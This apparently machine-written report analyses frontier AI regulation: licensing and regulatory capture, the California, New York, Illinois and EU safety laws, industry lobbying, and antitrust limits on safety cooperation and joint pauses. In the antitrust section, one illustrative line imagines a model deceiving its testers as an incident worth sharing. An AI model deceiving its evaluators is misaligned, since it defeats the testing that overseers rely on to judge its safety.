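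In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, with secret benchmarks run by the National Security Agency, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The order states that it authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes this clause as the most important in the document. On the day of the signing, Kristian Stout warned in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that the voluntary process could still turn into gatekeeping that favoured incumbents.

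Within weeks the order looked much less voluntary. The administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies at the government's request. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argued in Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had created licensing in practice. His main complaint was that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Five Democratic senators made a similar complaint about opaque standards in an August letter, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office announced in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

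The known cases do not show the government protecting incumbents. Both restricted models came from leading developers, and a smaller rival could have gained customers during the restrictions. But OpenAI was already discussing its plans with officials, and by 8 July, within two weeks of Ball's essay, the government had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress. A start-up without a Washington office might find unwritten rules much harder to satisfy.

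A licensing law could therefore leave officials with less discretion than they have now if it published the tests, set a deadline for each decision and let developers appeal to a court. Schiff's signing of the August letter is consistent with his later proposal for a licence. But a law can't remove discretion altogether while the tests are immature, because officials must still decide whether a model is safe when experts disagree about the same results. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that evaluations for dangerous abilities were at an early stage and depended heavily on the evaluator's judgement.

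Groups other than AI companies would also try to influence licensing decisions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies. They might press a central regulator to hold back models that could do their work, whether or not the models were dangerous. This would protect established professions at the expense of the largest AI developers, among others.

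### Standards that the leaders already meet

Someone has to write the licensing tests, and the people who know most about frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them. Anderljung and colleagues expected developers to try out safety practices, which could grow into industry standards and eventually into legal requirements. This is a sensible way to avoid rules that do not work, but it may also turn a leading developer's own practices into law.

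If OpenAI already spends $20 million a year on a certain kind of testing, a law requiring it would cost OpenAI nothing extra, while a competitor that tests differently would pay the full amount. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to avoid new spending of their own while forcing competitors up to the same level. The public would sometimes want this too, because if the leader's testing is good and the competitor's is careless, the purpose of the law is to make the competitor pay for better testing.

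Licensing can entrench the largest developers when it requires a particular procedure instead of a result. A standard designed for one very large chatbot might make little sense for a company that combines hundreds of small models, even if its product is just as safe. Regulators could instead set a level of safety and let each developer show how it reaches that level, but this requires reliable tests. Until those exist, regulators will be tempted to base the standard on what the leading developers do. Exempting small companies would not help a medium-sized company that still has to meet that standard.

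Leading companies can also use their influence to weaken a standard. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites research on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted with industry participation. Successive drafts became weaker until the protections for human rights were optional. A weak standard costs newcomers little to meet, so it does not entrench anybody in the way critics of licensing fear, but it fails to make AI safe.

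### What studies of regulatory capture have found

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in 1971, arguing that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes Stigler and cites Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (*AI & Society*, 2025), which applies such worries to AI. Metcalf explains that fast innovation, companies' superior knowledge and the concentration of resources make industries like AI especially easy to capture. All three conditions plainly hold for frontier AI. They indicate a risk of capture, but we can't tell from them which rules the companies would want.

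Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 with people who follow AI policy closely. Most were experts in the United States, and none worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers counted industry influence as regulatory capture only if it led to a policy against the public interest, so successful lobbying for a good law would not qualify.

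| Channel of industry influence | Interviews in which experts considered it important (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings | 13 |
| Influence on academics | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| The industry's prestige | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most experts feared that regulatory capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy against competitors. One expert thought that developers were not yet trying to block competitors this way because they had not turned AI into a successful business. That reason is out of date, now that Anthropic's annualised revenue has reached tens of billions of dollars and the leading companies have much more to protect. Most interviewees did not believe that companies had already captured American AI policy.

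Seventeen interviews are enough to show what worries specialists, but the counts do not measure how often those problems occur. The interviewers showed the experts a list of channels before asking which ones mattered, so the experts may have named some they would not have mentioned unprompted.

Birhane and colleagues searched 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, for regulatory capture. They checked the articles by hand against their list of 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances. According to *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, AI Accountability Lab's summary of the work, the articles concerned four events between 2023 and 2025: the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most common categories were influencing public debate and evading existing laws or interpreting them contentiously. The usual justifications were that regulation stifles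 innovation, that it is red tape and that the national interest requires restraint.

These are arguments against regulation, and a company that wanted licensing to keep out competitors would be unlikely to make them. Birhane and colleagues' results therefore agree with the interviews that industry mostly pushes for less regulation. But they say they did not measure the extent of capture. Their definition is also broad enough to include disputed readings of copyright law, and news articles are unlikely to report a company quietly asking for a helpful clause in a technical standard.

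OpenAI's public position has changed in ways that fit neither explanation well. By May 2025, Altman was telling the Senate that the industry needed regulation that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). In December 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to keep people in control of AI. If licensing would protect OpenAI's position so well, the company might have been expected to argue for it more consistently. The change could equally reflect an effort to please the politicians of the time.

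Critics on the right and the left draw different lessons from the risk of capture. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, uses the theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they sold alcohol illegally on Sundays. In R Street's version, AI safety advocates are the Baptists. The theory explains how a sincere campaign can end up serving a company's interests, but not whether the campaigners are right about the danger.

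Critics on the left tend to want strict rules with less industry involvement. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) supports regulation but argues that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. The AI Now Institute helped write a 2023 framework called *Zero Trust AI Governance*, which would make companies prove that their systems are not harmful, much as a licence would. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) blames some of today's concentration on Congress's failure to regulate the markets around AI, such as search engines and app stores, and calls for a new expert agency. These critics want to address regulatory capture by building a better regulator, whereas R Street's argument suggests regulating less.

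### The problem of open-weight models

Licensing would be hardest on developers that publish their models' weights. Anderljung and colleagues propose matching the conditions of release to the risk. They give the example of an assistant that can help design new vaccines but, without safeguards, could also predict which pathogens would escape a vaccine's protection. Its developer might have to check users' identities, restrict how they adapt the model and watch for misuse. A company can do all of this if it runs the model on its own servers, but it can do none of it once it publishes the weights, because anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. A company that hosts its model could therefore get a licence for one that an open-weight developer could never lawfully release.

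Licensing's entrenching effect follows from the safety argument, so better drafting would not remove it. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are publicly available. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restricting who can build AI would be dangerous, because thousands of products would share the flaws of a few approved models. They would put more effort into making society resilient to misuse, for example by strengthening computer security. Anderljung and colleagues also want some of these defences, and suggest that companies making synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences. The two groups disagree about whether such defences would be enough on their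 own. They seem more likely to be enough against cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses, than against a new pathogen, which might require a vaccine that doesn't exist yet.

Limits on open weights would help companies that sell access to closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, by removing a free competitor. They would not protect every large company. Meta has published weights, and Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, where developers share them. An American licence would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing its weights, so American open-weight developers could lose users to Chinese ones with little improvement in safety.

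### Regulating the developer instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes a different way to exempt small firms. Most proposals would regulate any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. This one would regulate companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or compute, which in the United States would probably mean five to ten firms. Financial regulators have long taken this approach, supervising each bank as a whole because its products change too quickly to regulate one at a time.

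They argue in part that training compute has become a bad guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed later that month. Training compute is also getting harder to define. Regulators would have to decide whether to count failed runs, or the compute that one model uses to produce training data for another. Companies could arrange their training to stay just under the threshold, and officials would have to investigate whether they had.

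A fixed compute threshold affects entrenchment because, as compute gets cheaper, it covers more companies that are nowhere near the frontier. To limit this, California's bill added a second condition, a training cost of at least $100 million. A threshold based on a company's total spending does not cover start-ups until they are large.

Supervising the company could also shorten delays if each new model no longer needed its own permission. According to SmarterX, Ball proposed in 2026 that government-certified auditors check each developer against its own published safety framework. No developer would then have to adopt a competitor's methods. But a developer can write itself a weak framework, and a regulator with the power to reject weak frameworks would need much the same discretion that Ball objects to in the current system.

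The approach could also exempt dangerous models. The 20,000-chip training run described earlier would have cost about $190 million in 2024. If the compute needed for the same abilities falls threefold a year, the slowest of the estimates that Barnett cites, an equally capable model would cost about $21 million two years later. A company could train it and publish the weights while staying far below a spending threshold of, say, $1 billion. Critics of licensing want to protect this kind of competition when the model is merely useful, but the same exemption would cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

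## Whom do the AI safety laws bind, and who lobbied over them?

California, New York, Illinois and the EU have passed safety rules for frontier developers, none of which requires a licence. The three American laws put nearly all their duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so it is hard to argue that they entrench the leading companies. The EU's rules have no revenue exemption and could burden newcomers more. Large companies mostly fought the first strict bill, in California, and some later supported weaker ones.

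### Four laws and their triggers

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of SB 53's wording.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
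|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; for most duties, also revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE | Same | Same, but report within 72 hours; register and share the regulator's costs | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
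| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Training above about 10²³ operations; extra duties above 10²⁵; no revenue test | Documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data; above 10²⁵, also risk assessment, testing, incident reports and security | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets two levels of duty. Any company that trains a model above the compute threshold must publish a short report on it, including its release date and intended uses. The company must also tell the state about critical safety incidents and may not punish employees who report serious dangers. The law's civil penalties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must also publish a framework that explains how they identify catastrophic risks,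 reduce them and protect their models from theft. The revenue test counts companies under common control, so Google couldn't avoid these additional duties by training models in a small subsidiary.

Under the law, each large developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can fine a developer that doesn't follow its framework. The law sets no minimum standard for how safe a model has to be, so a developer can get away with promising little, as under Ball's auditing proposal. The legislature noted that the major developers had already published such frameworks voluntarily, so the law added little to their costs.

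New York comes closer to requiring a licence. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the regulator's costs. But the statement lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the Act gives officials no power to refuse a company because its model is dangerous, so this is a registration requirement. Illinois has a similar rule.

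The fees are unlikely to keep any developer out of the market. New York will divide the office's costs among developers "pro rata" but doesn't specify in proportion to what. If the office cost $10 million a year and ten companies paid equal shares, a developer with $600 million in annual revenue would pay less than 0.2% of that revenue.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly audit by an outsider with no financial interest in the developer. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, not whether the model is safe.

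The EU's rules apply to general-purpose AI models, whatever their developer's revenue. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that can generate language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. The Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission, and may argue that the model is less capable than expected for its compute. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing a systemic risk.

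Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing and order developers to reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Act also lets it restrict or recall a model, which is the closest any of the four laws comes to a veto, although a developer doesn't need permission before release.

### What three companies would owe

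A hyperscaler with $300 billion in annual revenue that trains its own models with more than 10²⁶ operations would be subject to every duty in the table. One of California's $1 million penalties would equal about two minutes of its revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $9 billion. If the company stopped training models and only rented out compute, it would have no duties under these rules, because none of them comes from owning data centres.

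A frontier developer with $10 billion in revenue that rents all its chips has the same duties, because the laws assign them based on who trained the model, regardless of who owns the hardware. Complying would cost a tiny share of its revenue, as in the earlier licensing example.

The third company is a start-up with $50 million in revenue that adapts an open-weight model for hospitals. It has no duties under the California and New York laws, even if the original model took more than 10²⁶ operations, because those laws define a frontier developer by the compute the company itself has used. Illinois's definition doesn't mention whose compute counts, so on a strict reading the start-up might have to publish the short report and report incidents there, though the state's fines for breaking those duties apply only to large developers.

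In the EU, the start-up takes on a developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the compute that trained the original model. For the model described earlier, which took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a third would cost about $63 million at early 2024 prices, more than the start-up's entire revenue. For a smaller model with 30 billion parameters and 6 trillion training tokens, a third would cost about $2 million. If the start-up exceeded this lower limit, it would only have to document its own changes.

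If a start-up doesn't know how much compute the original model took, it can use a third of the EU's own threshold instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model with systemic risk, that third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly $17 million at the same prices. Separate EU rules on high-risk uses of AI could still apply to the start-up's hospital product, though lawmakers have postponed most of those rules.

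A newcomer that trains its own large model before it has much revenue has better grounds for complaint than any of these three. The American laws require little of it, but in the EU, a training run of 10²⁵ operations, which would have cost about $52 million in early 2024, would subject it to the same risk assessment and security duties as Google. Publishing the weights would not exempt it, because the exemptions for open-source models don't cover models with systemic risk.

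The EU's fines could also weigh more heavily on a small developer. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company with €50 million in turnover could be fined up to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover, while the limit for a very large company is 3%. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, but a cautious investor might still take the maximum into account.

### The fight over SB 1047

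California's first attempt, SB 1047, which had the $100 million cost condition, was much stricter than SB 53. It would have required developers to hire outside auditors and to be able to shut a model down.

The companies that could most easily have afforded to comply with the bill mostly opposed it. Google and Meta sent letters of concern to its author, Senator Scott Wiener, and OpenAI said that regulating AI was a job for the federal government, as ThePrint reported. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Some opponents had no obvious commercial motive. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the speaker of California's Assembly that the bill still had substantial problems after amendments.

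Anthropic instead offered in July 2024 to support the bill if lawmakers changed it. Its main request was that they do less policing of developers before any harm had occurred. A month later, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the legislature had adopted many of its amendments and left out many others, and that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Anthropic did influence the text, but its main request would have lightened the burden on every covered developer, which would be an odd request if it wanted to burden competitors.

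One of Newsom's objections when he vetoed the bill was nearly the opposite of the entrenchment complaint. He said a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

### Weaker laws and warmer companies

The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025. OpenAI had asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or EU arrangements in place of California's rules. The final law allows something similar for incident reports, but only if there is an equivalent federal rule. An earlier version of the bill would have required audits from 2030, according to the California State Assembly, but the final law does not require them.

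New York's law was weakened more before it was final. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December under an agreement to change it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final text lowers the fines and omits the audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also adopts California's $500 million revenue test. The changes therefore helped newcomers as well as the largest developers, and were a loss for anyone who wanted strict rules.

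OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's SB 315, which passed with only five senators against it, the Daily Herald reported. Capitol News Illinois wrote that lawmakers, urged by industry lobbyists, wanted to create a "de facto" national standard. Any developer that operates in several states saves money if the states' rules match, so companies could lobby for such a standard without an anticompetitive motive. But their lobbying could also lead to a national standard that suits OpenAI and Anthropic.

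NetChoice, a trade association whose members have long included Amazon, Google and Meta, opposed the audits, while noting that it didn't necessarily speak for its members. Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Opposition Testimony*, argued that no agreed standards exist for such audits, that qualified auditors don't yet exist, and that compliance costs hurt start-ups most. The last argument doesn't work against the audits, which apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Bos also criticized a ban on deploying models with an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", but the law that passed doesn't include that ban.

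The shortage of auditors is a more serious problem, and it could favour incumbents in a way that Bos didn't mention. If only a few firms can do the work, OpenAI and Google may book them first. A developer that has just passed the revenue threshold would have 90 days before the audit duty applied to it, and might struggle to find an auditor in that time.

Companies pressed for lighter rules in Europe too. In a 2022 paper, OpenAI told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. Time magazine obtained the paper and reported on it in June 2023, weeks after Altman had asked the US Senate for licensing. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, as PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. The code is voluntary, but Meta must still obey the Act and show its compliance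 in some other way.

### The accusation against Anthropic

In October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic on X of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a week later that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

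Amodei is right about the exemption, and the start-up in the example above has no obligations under SB 53. Sacks would have a better case against other state laws, such as Colorado's 2024 law on AI in hiring and lending, which covered much smaller companies. Amodei's point about customers is weaker, because a company can want start-ups as customers without wanting them as competitors. Anthropic also markets itself as a careful developer, so it may gain when the law makes its rivals publish their safety assessments, but that gain doesn't keep anyone out of the market. A company trying to exclude rivals would have wanted a low revenue threshold or limits on open weights, and SB 53 has neither.

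Political spending records show that the AI industry is divided over regulation. According to federal lobbying filings for 2024, Meta spent about $24 million, OpenAI $1.8 million and Anthropic $0.7 million on all subjects, not only AI safety. Much larger sums have since gone into elections. Leading the Future, a political group that wants one federal standard instead of separate state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored RAISE and was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI regulation.

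Andreessen Horowitz invests in many start-ups, so its concern for small companies may well be sincere, but it also owns part of OpenAI. OpenAI supported Illinois's law, while its president, Brockman, funded a campaign against separate state laws as an individual. The two positions are compatible if the aim is a single, fairly light set of rules.

### Federal pre-emption and weak enforcement

Large companies mostly fought the strict bill and accepted milder ones. That behavior fits an effort to keep the rules light for themselves better than it fits the claim that they wrote the rules to exclude rivals. Federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws, could keep the rules light across the whole country at once.

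The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Members of Congress have since sought a deal in which developers accept some federal duties and states lose some of their powers.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group complained that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By September, Senate negotiators wanted to go further,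 with a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, while also overriding state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

The Senate draft would come closer to licensing than any of the four current laws, and it would raise the same problems of delay and official discretion as Schiff's licensing bill. The danger in the House draft is that a mild federal duty could replace Illinois's audits, which would save money for every large developer, including those that had publicly supported the audits.

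When Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, he said many politicians in Washington were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", the Springfield Business Journal reported. Pritzker was blaming capture for too little regulation, whereas Sacks had blamed it for too much. The companies' behaviour fits Pritzker's account better, although a member of Congress can also oppose state laws because they sincerely object to fifty different sets of rules.

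Rules can also remain in force but have little effect. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, which found the planned staff and budget of the EU's AI Office inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. An office without enough engineers has to rely on what developers tell it. In the American states, the penalties may be too small. A developer with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in almost $580 million a week, so if breaking its own safety framework let it launch a model a week before a rival, a $1 million fine would be a minor expense.

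## Does antitrust law stop AI developers from cooperating on safety?

Where safety laws require little, AI developers could still agree among themselves to be more careful. Such agreements might ease the race between them, which many safety researchers consider dangerous, but agreements between competitors are suspect under competition law. Most cooperation on safety is probably legal. The main exception is an agreement to delay or pause new models, which could also do the most to slow the race.

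### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law from 1890, bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts apply one of two tests. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are usually illegal *per se*, or in themselves, and good intentions are no defence. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

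Suppose OpenAI and Google agreed never to sell their safest models for less than $30 a month, to pay for more testing. They would almost certainly lose in court, however well they spent the money. If they built a testing tool together instead, a court would look at how the project actually affected competition.

Losing is expensive, because private plaintiffs can win three times their losses. Customers who had overpaid by $1 billion could collect $3 billion.

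In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that aim to restrict competition or have that effect. Its examples include agreements that limit "technical development", which would probably cover an agreement to pause AI development. But companies can defend any agreement by showing that it brings progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in place. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines cooperation between AI developers mainly under EU law, and argues that designing the cooperation carefully could resolve much of its tension with competition law.

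### Sharing reports, research and tests

Sharing incident reports is the kind of cooperation least likely to violate antitrust law. If a developer warns its rivals that a model deceived its testers, they can look for the same fault in their own models without learning anything about prices. A report that also reveals launch dates, costs or customers might violate the law, because rivals could use those details to compete less hard.

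Passing the information through a third party doesn't remove this danger. The Justice Department accused Agri Stats, which collects data from meat processors, of circulating sensitive information that helped the processors raise prices and cut output. The case ended in a settlement, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts should raise few antitrust problems if they stick to technical facts, but the Call doesn't protect anyone from a lawsuit.

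Joint safety research usually falls under the rule of reason. In the US, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees this treatment for research contracts. Companies that notify the authorities also limit any damages to the actual loss, which would be $1 billion in the example above. But the Act excludes deals that restrict sales or divide markets, and it covers only work under a contract, which researchers who have just found a dangerous flaw may not want to wait for.

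OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. Testing unreleased models would catch more problems before they reached customers, but it would also show each company what the other was about to sell.

Common testing standards are generally lawful if any developer can use them and each decides for itself what to do with the results. Their legality is doubtful if competitors use them to exclude a rival. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court refused antitrust immunity to a maker of steel pipes for electrical wiring. The company and its allies had packed a standards meeting with supporters to keep plastic pipes out of a safety code. If closed-model developers wrote a safety test that no open-weight model could pass, they might face a similar complaint.

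Companies can also abuse a standard by agreeing not to do better than it requires. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. (Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel.) The Commission did not object to some of their other technical cooperation, such as standardizing the filler neck for the cleaning fluid. Similarly, AI developers could share a minimum safety test, but they could not agree to do no more than it requires.

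### Why a pause is the hardest case

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have made the best-developed proposal for a joint pause. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and other developers would stop work on similar models. The developers would then investigate the danger, add precautions and resume only when the models met agreed safety thresholds. Felstead assesses four versions of the scheme.

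| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer has a contract with the same auditor, whose findings trigger pauses | Uncertain, because one developer's failed test limits another's output |
| Pausing agreement | Developers promise one another to pause | High, because a court may treat it as illegal *per se* |
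| Legal requirement | A law orders developers to pause | None, because they are obeying the law |

In a later article, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) points out that a pause works only if developers commit to it, can check on one another and punish cheating, and that these same features would help a plaintiff prove that they had made an illegal agreement.

Developers could argue that the rule of reason should apply because courts have little experience with such arrangements. In 1984, the Supreme Court applied it to a limit on televised college football because teams have to agree on some rules to play at all. That case doesn't help developers much, since they can sell AI models without agreeing on anything with each other.

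Even under the rule of reason, a court might strike down an agreement between AI developers to pause development. An engineers' association banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings and bridges. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from them. But unsafe bridges also endanger people who never hired an engineer. Developers have a better argument in the size of the possible disaster, though no court has yet ruled on that argument.

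### A slowdown goes to court

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that precautions could keep up. He thought some safety conversations between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would not wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

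According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and a court order ending the alleged agreement. Their complaint relies on public statements and press reports rather than secret emails, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs do not accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns, and they don't have to under the *per se* rule.

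The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Executives can favour a slowdown in public, and their companies can discuss safety in private, without agreeing to anything. OpenAI also launched several models that month, which makes a firm agreement to slow down harder to believe. But the plaintiffs cite Amodei's remark about a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk. If the court agrees, other executives may avoid asking in public whether cooperation is legal.

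### A deterrent or a cover

The lawsuit supports the view that antitrust law discourages useful work. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) makes the fullest case for this, though its authors are hardly neutral, since their institute advised on a bill to create an exemption. Its best evidence concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's. American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation and, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it at all.

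Fear of the law has not stopped all cooperation, however. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that three of the Forum's members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, were using it to exchange information that helps detect distillation, though they were unsure how much they could lawfully share. Felstead doubts that most legitimate safety work would break the law. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep secrets, and legal risk gives them a convenient excuse.

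Critics fear that developers could use safety as a cover for a cartel, an agreement among competitors not to compete. A joint pause in research can be very profitable. Suppose four developers each spend $10 billion a year on research to avoid falling behind. If they all stop for six months, each saves $5 billion, and none loses customers to a better model from the other three. This would give them a reason to agree to a pause even if none of them believed AI was dangerous.

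The leading AI developer may gain most from a pause, which would preserve its lead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The Trump administration, which rarely sides with competition critics, dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

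A pause would save the leaders money, but it would hurt them badly if Meta or a Chinese developer stayed outside the agreement and overtook them. Even so, sincerity is a poor test of such an agreement, because Amodei may believe everything he says about the danger and a pause could still enrich Anthropic at its customers' expense. The conflict is milder for distillation, where sharing information could protect national security as well as shield the companies from cheaper rivals.

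### Four possible remedies

Official guidance would be the quickest remedy. In a 2024 submission to a US government agency, Anthropic said regulators should explain what kinds of safety coordination current antitrust law permits. That December, the two antitrust agencies instead withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. According to the American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*, the agencies called the methods outdated and said the guidelines failed to address technologies such as AI.

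The old guidelines would have given the largest developers only limited help. One "safety zone" covered collaborations with a combined market share of up to 20%, which the leading developers could easily exceed. Another covered research if at least three independent rival efforts remained.

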